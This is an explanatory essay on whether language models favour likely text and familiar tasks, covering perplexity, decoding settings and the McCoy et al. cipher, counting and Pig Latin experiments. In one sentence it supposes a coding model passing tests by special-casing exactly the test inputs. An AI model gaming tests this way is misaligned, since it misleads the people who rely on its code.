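# Do language models favour likely text and familiar problems over harder alternatives?

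## What the claim says and how likelihood is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers and teachers often say that language models take the easy way out. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (Ding, 2025) says that they follow the path of least resistance, producing "low-perplexity sequences" that are in line with their training text and avoiding complex reasoning when something simpler will do. Ding uses this claim to argue for setting students more tightly specified projects, and supports it with three earlier works and with grades from three data science courses.

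The claim combines at least four separate claims that need different evidence. It also uses the words "perplexity", which is a technical measure with some odd properties, and "preferring", which can mean several things when the subject is a program.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the opening "So long and thanks for" and pretend that only four tokens exist. The network gives each token a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, several hundred times for a page of prose.

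The output also depends on the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the resulting text is generic and often repetitive, which is why developers seldom use it. Plain sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" comes up 44% of the time and the program picks a less likely token more often than not. Very improbable tokens are so numerous that, together, they turn up often enough under plain sampling to produce strange sentences. Developers therefore adjust the temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before the softmax step. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95; at 10 the four tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Bland output may therefore result partly from a setting the developer chose, as well as from what the model learned.

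The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the network to make the token that came next more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given that token. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods of the next stage, post-training: further training on selected examples, rewards for outputs that people rate highly, and rewards for outputs whose correctness a developer can verify, as in mathematics or code. All of these change the probabilities the model learned in pretraining, so text that is likely under a finished assistant may not be common on the web. Ding's phrase leaves out this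 effect of post-training.

Post-training also produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a riddle about something dark that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then fitted an explanation to it. A reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean. The written steps become part of the text from which the model predicts its answer. An answer that was improbable straight after the question can become highly probable after a page of working, so which answer is most likely depends on how much the model has already written.

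### Likelihood and perplexity

The likelihood of a piece of text is the probability that a model gives to the whole of it. To find it, multiply the probabilities of the tokens, each computed with the preceding text in view. Take a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Its likelihood is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125 = 1/64, or about 0.016. Each further token multiplies the result by a number that is at most one, so long texts have tiny likelihoods whatever they contain. Perplexity corrects for this by inverting the likelihood and taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens:

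perplexity = (1 / likelihood)^(1/n) = 64^(1/3) = 4

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally probable tokens at every step. If a text has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, adding a fourth with the same probability lowers the likelihood from 1/64 to 1/256 but leaves the perplexity at 4. Lower perplexity means that the text is more likely per token, and the minimum is 1, for text that the model predicts with certainty.

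Every quantity in the formula depends on more than the text. Different models give the same words different probabilities. They may also split the words into different tokens, which changes n, so Jurafsky and Martin recommend comparing perplexities only between models that split text in the same way. The probabilities also depend on context. The name "Darwin" is improbable at the start of a text but close to certain after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* followed by the word "Charles".

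*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) treats the probability of a sentence as a combination of how likely its message is and how well formed its wording is. "He went to the store" is likelier than "Cordelia went to the store" because people more often have occasion to write it, though both are grammatical. An ungrammatical sentence can even be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is likelier. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

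Perplexity varies with the length of a text, although it is meant to correct for length. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, ran a large version of GPT-2 over 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles and found that short passages had much higher perplexities than long ones. One likely reason is that a model has little context for the first few words. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77 and 188 separately, and 61 when joined. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage cut the average from 412 to 36, though it made the writing worse. Removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. A few extreme passages dominate these averages, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size. Still, a study that compares answers that differ in length, repetition or punctuation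 can find a gap in perplexity that has nothing to do with familiarity.

Perplexity does not measure truth, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that nothing in next-token training enforces it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves, for the toy task of copying a string of zeros and ones, that perplexity can be low even when the copy is wrong. Suppose a model copies a string with complete confidence, however far the string is extended. Once the string is long enough, flipping one digit barely changes the model's predictions, so the model writes out the original string instead of the altered one. The copy is wrong at one digit, and perplexity averages the penalty for that digit over the whole string. If the model gives the correct digit a probability of one in a thousand and is certain of the rest, the perplexity is about 2 for a string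 of ten digits and about 1.007 for a string of a thousand. The proof assumes greedy decoding and a common type of model design. In practice, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, followed the predicted trend with some noise.

The same work shows that perplexity mixes confidence with correctness. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence. By the formula of Veličković and colleagues, a model that is right 90% of the time and always 99.9% confident has a perplexity of about 2.0. A model that is right only 80% of the time, with 80% confidence, has a lower, and so better, perplexity of about 1.65. The less accurate model scores better because perplexity heavily penalises the other model's confident mistakes.

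Difficulty is also separate from likelihood. A list of random digits has a perplexity of about 10 if each digit is one token, but writing one takes no reasoning. The last line of a long proof may be nearly certain given the lines before it, even if the proof was hard to find.

Perhaps the most natural assumption in Ding's sentence is that low-perplexity text must lie close to the training data. Researchers can check this when the training data are public. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) did so in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, using Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training corpus anyone can search. They had it continue 800 prompts on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography. They took every run of six tokens from the output in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9, then looked for exact matches in the corpus. Only 41% of the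 4,701 runs had one. The share was 67% for drugs, a subject with long, fixed names, and 25% for nuclear physics. About a fifth of the runs were predictable because they repeated wording from the prompt.

The 41% figure is imprecise. The search tool split text into tokens differently from the model, which could hide real matches, while taking prompts from the corpus raised some counts. An exact match is also a much stricter standard than resemblance, since a phrase can follow the patterns of the training text without appearing in it. The study weakens the inference that likely text is copied, but leaves open whether likely text resembles the training data in looser ways.

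### Four claims in one sentence

Ding's mention of low-perplexity sequences suggests a *likelihood effect*, meaning that a model is more accurate when the correct answer is likely text, on a task where likelihood should not matter. For example, a model copying a handwritten guest list into a table might copy "Johnson" correctly but also write "Johnson" for a guest whose name really is spelled "Jonhson", even though the task is the same for both names.

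The part of the claim about alignment with training data suggests *substitution*, or answering the well-known version of a problem instead of the version asked. For example, a hiker might ask how long to boil an egg at 4,000 metres, where water boils at a lower temperature, and get the time for sea level.

A model avoids complex reasoning by taking a *shortcut*, an easier way to reach an answer or a reward that skips the work the task was meant to require. For example, it might summarise a long report using only the first page. *Free selection* is a model's choice of topic, dataset or task when the request leaves that choice open. Ding's example is an assignment to analyse a dataset of one's choice, where the worry is that the model will pick one that thousands of tutorials have already analysed.

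These often occur together, so one phrase can seem to cover them, but any of them can occur alone. The model that miscopies "Jonhson" may have gone through every token of the list. In the egg example, the right answer is a larger number of minutes, which is as ordinary a piece of text as the wrong answer, so the model's error was to answer a different question. A coding model might pass a test by writing a bizarre special case for exactly the inputs the test uses. This shortcut may be very *unlikely* text that few human programmers would write, but training with rewards could encourage it. And a model that makes the conventional choice of an overused dataset may then analyse it thoroughly and correctly.

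So evidence for one of the four is not evidence for the others. For example, a drop in accuracy on unlikely answers is weak evidence of which project a model would choose, as is a preference for famous datasets of whether it cuts corners once it has started.

### What "prefer" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model prefers one text to another if it gives that text a higher probability. It can also be said to prefer the text it rates higher when asked for a score or verdict, or the option it chooses when offered two. The three can give different results, and none requires the model to want anything.

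Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, measured the gap between the first two senses. One of their tests used sentence pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". They read off the probability that a model gave to each ending, then separately asked the model which word was more likely to come next. Across six models of the time, the stated judgments did not consistently match the probabilities. The probabilities were generally as good or better at picking the sensible option, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Today's models are far more capable, so the size of the gap has surely changed, but the distinction remains. It has also become harder to study. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities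 for one of its models two days before their paper's acceptance. Anyone studying a closed model may have to estimate likelihood with an open one, whose probabilities may differ.

A fair test has to change one thing and hold the rest constant. When Hu and colleagues compared sentences in closely matched pairs, models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When they pooled all the same sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones using only the same models' probabilities, the separation was poor, scoring at most 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the pool, differences in message obscured the differences in grammar.

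A test for a likelihood effect should vary only the likelihood of the correct answer, preferably as measured on the model under test, and keep the task, the number of steps and the length of the answer fixed. A test for substitution should change one decisive fact in a familiar problem without making the problem harder, because famous problems are often also easy. Paired scoring helps here because it credits a model only if its answer changes when the decisive fact does; otherwise a model that always gives the same reply is right half the time. An answer can be called a shortcut only if the model is known to be capable of the full work, since otherwise it may have had no other answer to give. Tests of free selection should either offer options of equal quality in shuffled order or compare the model's choices with those of people given the same open request, because students left to pick their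 own dataset also tend to pick the famous one.

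## Why next-word training could favour likely text

A likelihood effect would be strange in an ordinary computer program such as a spreadsheet, which adds unusual numbers as accurately as common ones. The best-developed reason to expect the effect in a language model comes from *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it, and the "embers" are the traces it leaves when people use the model for something else.

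### The argument from the training objective

The method, which comes from biology and cognitive science, is to predict how a system will behave from the problem that shaped it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer version of the same work, gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried food. A system can have problems when it takes on a job it did not develop for. The human spine descends from that of four-legged animals, and lower back pain is one consequence of standing upright.

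Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expect them to favour probable text even on tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as reversing a list or decoding a cipher. They expect unlikely answers to be harder for a model than likely ones, but do not argue that any of these tasks is impossible for it.

The analysis leaves out post-training, on the conjecture that next-word training matters more because it lasts much longer. That conjecture was made before reasoning models existed, and training with rewards can also change which answers are probable.

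Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, makes the argument more exact:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer once the question is known. P(answer) is the prior, or how probable the answer was before anyone looked at the details of the question. P(question | answer) measures how well the two fit, meaning how probable this question would be if this were the answer. Statisticians call that factor the likelihood, but "fit" avoids confusion with the likelihood of a text. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The missing constant is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

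Rot-13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, so "bank" becomes "onax" and "tank" becomes "gnax". Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, which has a perfect fit, while every other sentence has a fit of zero. Zero times any prior is still zero, so a perfect decoder would never need the prior.

A neural network is unlikely to estimate the fit perfectly, however. It gives wrong sentences a little of the fit, and the prior then affects whether it outputs one of them or the right one. Bayes' rule therefore produces a likelihood effect only when the estimate is unreliable.

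### A worked example

Suppose a coded message reads "Meet me at the tank at noon", but "Meet me at the bank at noon" is 1,000 times more likely before any decoding. The model's reading of the cipher then provides fairly strong evidence for "tank", favouring it by 200 to 1. But 1,000 divided by 200 is 5, so the wrong sentence is still 5 times more likely.

If the model writes out the conversion letter by letter before it answers, the evidence for "tank" might rise to 100,000 to 1. The prior would still favour "bank" by 1,000 to 1, but the combined odds would now favour the correct sentence by 100 to 1.

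These invented figures show how the prior and the reliability of the computation together affect the probability of the right answer. The table gives that probability when only two sentences are possible, and adds a case in which the wrong sentence is only 50 times more likely under the prior.

| Evidence for the right sentence | Wrong one 50 times likelier beforehand | Wrong one 1,000 times likelier beforehand |
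|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no information) | 2% | 0.1% |
| 200 to 1 | 80% | 17% |
| 100,000 to 1 | 99.95% | 99% |

The likelihood effect is 63 percentage points in the middle row and about one point in the bottom row. So if the argument is right, the effect should shrink as the model's computation becomes more reliable, whether through written steps, a larger network or more training on the task.

The prior's influence has not weakened, though. In the bottom row, the model errs about 1% of the time in one column and 0.05% in the other, still a twentyfold difference. A test can easily miss this difference if the model gets nearly everything right, so McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which the models of the time made mistakes. When they let GPT-4 write out steps on ciphers, its accuracy rose, but it was still more accurate when the answer was likely text.

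The analysis also predicts where the fit will be least reliable. A model has trained little on tasks that are rare in its training text, so its accuracy should drop on an unusual version of a task even if that version is no more complex than the usual one. Unusual questions should lower accuracy less, because networks often handle new inputs well once they have learned a task. The exceptions are questions whose answers cannot be worked out and must have appeared in training, such as a public figure's date of birth. When a model has learned almost nothing about how to do a task, its answer comes almost entirely from the prior. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this is why GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous quotation when given an unusual cipher.

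On this account, a model can favour likely text without trying to save effort. If the evidence is weak and most encoded messages are ordinary sentences, guessing the ordinary sentence is the best policy, although it fails on the rare message that is about a tank. A model that writes "bank" instead may have used everything it could extract from the cipher. People do something similar. In an experiment cited by McCoy and colleagues, readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle.

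Finding that language models favour likely text and familiar problems would not prove that next-word prediction is the cause. McCoy and colleagues note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how likely a word sequence is, and that almost any system that learns from statistics would do better on common tasks.

### When the right step is hard to learn

Next-word training could also favour easy text in a way that is closer to Ding's claim about avoiding complex reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines why reasoning models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly instead of solving a problem.

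In a hypothetical training text, the writer takes a useful next step 70% of the time and repeats earlier work the other 30%. Repetition is easy to imitate, but the useful step depends on the problem. If the model cannot tell which of five possible steps is right, it does best by splitting the 70% evenly among them, at 14% each, because next-word training penalises confident mistakes. Repetition keeps its full 30%, which makes it the most probable single choice. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable choice, so it repeats earlier work every time, even though the writer usually took a useful step.

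Pipis and colleagues prove the general version for the extreme case in which the model ignores the context. If the easy action has probability p in the training text and the model cannot distinguish between n hard actions, it assigns p to the easy action and (1 − p)/n to each hard one. They also trained small networks to find paths through graphs with five branches, using the 70% and 30% proportions. At low temperatures, the networks kept returning to the start.

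Open reasoning models show a similar pattern on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Under greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B fell into loops in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on. If the small model had learned to match the larger one perfectly, it would not loop more often, so imperfect learning must be part of the cause. The small model also looped on 51% of the hardest problems but only 13% of the easiest. In one case, Pipis and colleagues gave the larger model the small model's working from just before a loop, and the larger model continued and made progress.

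"The path of least resistance" aptly describes each step these models took, but not the whole answer. When the next step was hard, they fell back on something easy, and the resulting loops made their answers longer. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small models still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

### The likeliest text and typical text

So far the argument has concerned one answer competing with another. Ding makes the broader claim that models produce low-perplexity sequences. This does not follow from the training objective, because learning to make real text probable does not mean a model must write the most probable text it can.

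Next-word training gives a model the lowest average penalty when its predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a model that predicts heads with a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of about 0.33 per toss. If it predicts heads with a probability of 0.99 instead, its penalty is slightly lower on each head but much higher on each tail, and the average rises to about 0.47.

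Suppose the model then generates 100 tosses by sampling. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But its probability is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, so it almost never occurs. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than 100 heads, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they occur 13% of the time. Nearly all samples contain roughly 90 heads, and statisticians call such sequences typical. The most likely sequence has a perplexity of 1.11, while typical ones have a perplexity of about 1.38.

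*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows that the perplexity of a long text sampled from a language model settles near a value set by the model's average uncertainty, rather than falling towards the minimum. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising next-token loss yields a model whose output cannot be distinguished from the training text by tests restricted to a limited run of tokens. These results suggest that text sampled from a well-trained model is about as surprising as the text it was trained on.

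### What happens when a program searches for the likeliest text

Language models write poorly when made to produce their most probable output. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had a large version of GPT-2 continue 5,000 openings of web pages under different decoding rules. The human continuations had a perplexity of 12.38, where a lower score means the model finds the text more probable. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, produced text with a perplexity of 1.50, and 74% of its passages ended in a repeating loop, compared with 0.28% of the human ones. Beam search, which looks for a more probable whole text by keeping several promising partial texts at each step, had a perplexity of 1.48. When continuing a story about unicorns in the Andes, the model using beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university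 over and over. The paper found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable.

Plain sampling, by contrast, produced text that was less likely than human writing, with a perplexity of 22.73, and often incoherent. The intermediate settings matter most for Ding's claim. Sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.7, a common choice at the time, gave a perplexity of 3.48. The same model could therefore write text much more or much less predictable than a person's, depending on the sampling settings.

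In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a translation model's most likely German output for each of 2,169 English sentences. They didn't have to check every possible translation. Each added token lowers the probability, so their program could discard any unfinished translation that was already less likely than the best complete one. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most likely translation was empty. The search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while ordinary beam search scored 30.3 because it usually failed to find the most likely output.

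An empty output can be the most likely one because the probability of a good answer is split among many wordings. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the example of a scientific paper with 2^100 equally good abstracts, each with a probability of about 1 in 10^30. If one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten junk strings, each junk string has a probability of 1 in 10^13. Even a perfect model would therefore give each junk string a higher probability than any good abstract, though sampling from it would produce junk only once in a trillion attempts.

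Yoshida and colleagues searched for the likeliest replies of LLaMA-7B, a base model, to 1,000 requests and found that 70.7% were empty. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for two versions with further training on instructions. When the base model's likeliest reply was not empty, the request usually asked for a single fact. This suggests that the Bayesian argument applies better to short answers than to long ones. A short answer has few plausible alternatives, so the likeliest one is also common, and a strong prior can easily produce an error. An essay can be worded in so many ways that its likeliest version is a poor guide to what the model will write.

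Researchers disagree about why likely text degenerates. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue that the training objective gives too much probability to repetition and frequent words, and they made the text less repetitive by adding a penalty. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the cause is language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious. The junk-string example shows that even a perfect model could have the problem, and the looping students show that imperfect learning makes it worse. These explanations are compatible, and none supports the idea that models ordinarily write the most likely text available.

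According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually advise running reasoning models at temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops. But a temperature below 1 still shifts the output towards likely tokens, which can matter a good deal when a request leaves the choice open. Suppose a student asks for any dataset to analyse. Every suitable dataset fits the request equally well, so the choice depends on the model's prior. If one famous dataset has a probability of 30% and seventy others have 1% each, and each name is a single token, the famous one comes up 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 81% of the time at 0.6.

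### Does the objective determine the method?

One can accept all of this and still object that a training objective does not determine how a model works. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that even a very simple next-token predictor, whose predictions are a linear function of the preceding text, can compute anything that a computer can, because each token it writes becomes input for the next step. So a network trained on next-word prediction could in principle learn to shift letters exactly. It would then read a cipher so reliably that the prior would have almost no effect on its answer. The proof does not show that training on web text produces such a network.

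Networks also learn more than the training objective seems to require, including internal features that do not help predict the very next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) explains that these features develop because, during training, errors on later tokens also adjust what the network computes at earlier positions.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make a philosophical version of the objection. If one model were trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both would predict tokens, so token prediction could not explain why the first was bad at telling someone how to whisk an egg. They also compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers redesigned it with colours and moulds. They argue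 that post-training likewise changes a language model's function.

The Bayesian argument concerns the problem a language model solves rather than its inner workings. McCoy and colleagues state that they do not claim that models actually compute a prior and a fit. Two of the same researchers also worked on *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which develops this point using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. The scheme separates the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and how its parts carry out that procedure. Aerodynamics constrains every bird that flies without determining how any of them flaps its wings. Similarly, a Bayesian model can be useful even if a network only roughly approximates it, and the network's departures from it show what a study of the procedure has to explain.

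This is a fair defence, but it means the argument can predict only the direction of the effect for any particular model, not its size. The argument also risks fitting every result, because any likelihood effect, large or absent, can be explained afterwards by how reliable the model's computation must have been. To avoid this circular reasoning, an experimenter has to vary reliability separately, for example by giving one model the same ciphers with and without room for written steps. The gap between likely and unlikely answers should then narrow as accuracy approaches 100%.

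## Experiments that change only how likely the answer or the task is

McCoy and colleagues tested their argument by giving 11 tasks to five models from 2023 and early 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The tasks included putting reversed sentences back in order, counting the items in lists, sorting words, forming acronyms, multiplying and decoding ciphers. A short program could do every task perfectly, whatever the words or numbers were, except giving a public figure's date of birth, which requires memorised facts.

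### Building likely and unlikely sentences

The likely sentences were 100 real ones from Global Voices, an online news service. To make a less likely set, the researchers used another language model, RoBERTa, to replace some words with others that were improbable in that position but still grammatical. Each replacement had as many letters and tokens as the original. For the least likely set, they shuffled the words of these altered sentences, leaving the first and last in place. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

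Scoring the sentences with GPT-2 confirmed that the three sets differed in likelihood as answers but were about equally unlikely as questions, since any sentence in cipher is gibberish. Each model received an explanation of the task, plus an example if the instructions might be unclear, and answered at a temperature of 0.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy, from the longer preprint by McCoy and colleagues.

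| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a sentence in rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Across the five models, the likelihood of the answer had a statistically significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0, which scored zero on the cipher however likely the sentence was, and Claude 3, which formed rare acronyms about as well as common ones.

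Some rows are better evidence than others. Article swapping has the biggest gap but the least clean design. Its question and answer are almost the same text, so making one unlikely makes the other unlikely too, though further experiments suggested that the answer mattered more. The acronym test is the best controlled, although its gap of nine percentage points is the smallest. Every answer was a real word of seven letters and two tokens, the input words all came from the same common set, and only the familiarity of the answer changed, from words like STOPPED to words like GAMELIN. With 1,000 items at each level, the gap is far larger than chance would produce.

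In rot-13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and shifting by 13 twice returns every letter to where it started. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and encoded only 21% of them. The difficulty of the operation seems unlikely to explain this gap, but the outputs do differ, since decoding produces English and encoding produces gibberish.

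The likelihood of the question mattered much less, as the Bayesian argument predicts. When GPT-4 encoded sentences, its accuracy fell from 21% to 11% as the English became less likely, and three similar tasks showed no significant effect. But GPT-4 gave the correct date of birth for 99% of the most mentioned people and 23% of the least mentioned.

### Counting to 30 and to 29

When GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the list had 30 and 17% of the time when it had 29. Counting to 29 takes one fewer step, but the number 30 appears much more often in written text.

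Small numbers are generally both more common and easier to count to, so McCoy and colleagues had to separate the effect of frequency from the effect of size. They picked numbers that occur at least twice as often in web text as their close neighbours, and compared accuracy on each with accuracy on the two numbers below it and the two above. The average number was therefore the same in both groups, but the models were still much more accurate on the common ones.

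The exact percentages depend heavily on the prompt. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) had GPT-4 count how often one of two items occurred in a list, with 500 trials for each version of the question. For lists of 20 items, accuracy ranged from 30% to 76% across four versions that differed only in details such as the proportions of the two items. McCoy and colleagues saw a similar effect in arithmetic. Opening the prompt with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input" raised the models' scores, though the sentence adds no information. Comparing accuracy on 30 and 29 under one prompt is still valid, but GPT-4's 17% accuracy at counting to 29 would not necessarily hold under another prompt.

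### One cipher item

Shuffled sentences are ungrammatical as well as unlikely, so part of the gap in the table could be a difficulty with broken grammar. Another test avoids this. The researchers took each likely sentence and changed one word by a letter or two, so that the result was grammatical but odd. One of them was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13 this reads:

Ner gurl abj ohvyqvat n oevqtr bs gurve bjy?

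The last word of the coded sentence is "bjy". Moving each letter 13 places turns b into o, j into w and y into l, which gives "owl". GPT-4 answered "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It got every letter of the sentence right except the last, writing "own", the more likely word in ordinary English, instead of "owl".

Over the whole set, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the likely sentence more often than the correct one. For example, names that people "chanted" for security reasons became names that they "changed", a plan to collaborate with "otters" became one to collaborate with "others", and a "beige" responsibility became a "big" one.

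This is perhaps the most convincing experiment in the study, because the hypothesis predicted the specific wrong answer. If the cipher were merely hard, the errors should have been spread across many wrong answers. The same tendency is useful when the odd word is a mistake. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier tests in which models that had to repeat a sentence with a typo often corrected it. Most people would want that from an assistant that tidies up notes, but not from one that copies out a guest list.

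Some errors replaced a common word with a rarer one. One rot-2 message said that a decision "was influenced by the political climate of the time", which GPT-4 decoded as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", but the prompt contained words such as "cipher" and "decode", which make "decryption" more probable in that context. A GPT-2 score for the sentence alone does not account for this effect.

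### Common and rare versions of a task

The other half of the study varied how often a task appears in web text. Here are GPT-4's results on pairs of similar tasks:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rarer version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | Decode rot-2 | 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin (ending "-ay") | 39% | Translate into an invented variant (ending "-uv") | 13% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
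| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

The common formula in the fourth row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. To check whether sorting in reverse is harder in itself, which could explain the last row, the researchers also tested GPT-4 on sorting numbers. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, but mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing the order was not a problem in itself.

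In the cipher experiments, GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, the shift that Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of two. A person who could decode shifts of one and three could also decode a shift of two, so GPT-4 had evidently not learned a general procedure for shifting letters, at least not one it could use without writing out steps. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, so not every model at the time had this weakness.

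The evidence on task frequency is weaker than the evidence on answer likelihood. Experimenters can choose how likely an answer is, but they can't control how often a task appears on the web, and people may do some tasks more often because they are easier. Task frequencies also have to be estimated from public collections of text because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data. These estimates don't perfectly predict GPT-4's performance. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the collection that McCoy and colleagues searched, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three.

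The comparison that best avoids these problems uses varieties of Pig Latin that differ only in what they add to words starting with a vowel. "And" becomes "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In one large collection of text, the researchers found 68 mentions of the first variety, 46 of the second, 26 of the third and 8 of the fourth. GPT-4's accuracy rose with these counts, from 23% to 42%. It is hard to argue that "-way" is inherently easier to write than "-hay".

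A low score on a rare task does not by itself show that the model substituted a more familiar task. When GPT-4 failed at rot-2, it did not return the rot-13 decoding of the message. Its answers on rare shifts were mostly unrelated to either the correct sentence or the rot-13 decoding. On rot-10, they were an average of 68 single-letter edits from the correct sentence, compared with 3 on rot-13.

### The rerun on a reasoning model

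OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company had used rewards to train it for reasoning, so it was a good test of whether the effects survive a different kind of training. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the same tasks, leaving out the largest sets of items because the model was expensive to run.

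The likelihood effect persisted in o1-preview, which decoded 92% of the most likely sentences on the cipher task and 47% of the least likely. Both figures were far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was slightly larger in percentage points. Accuracy also rose with the likelihood of the answer on the Pig Latin, article-swapping and reversal tasks.

By contrast, the difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, with o1-preview scoring about the same on both versions in all five pairs. It formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But scores this high can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that sorting depended on later letters, the model did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. The researchers also tested rot-13 and rot-12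 on less likely sentences, and the model did better on rot-13, although it had scored about the same on both ciphers with likely sentences.

The study also measured difficulty by the number of tokens in o1's written reasoning, which OpenAI reported even though it hid the reasoning itself from users. On all four tasks that varied the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy on the two was almost identical, and more for rot-12 than for rot-13. Token use was almost the same within each of the other three pairs of tasks.

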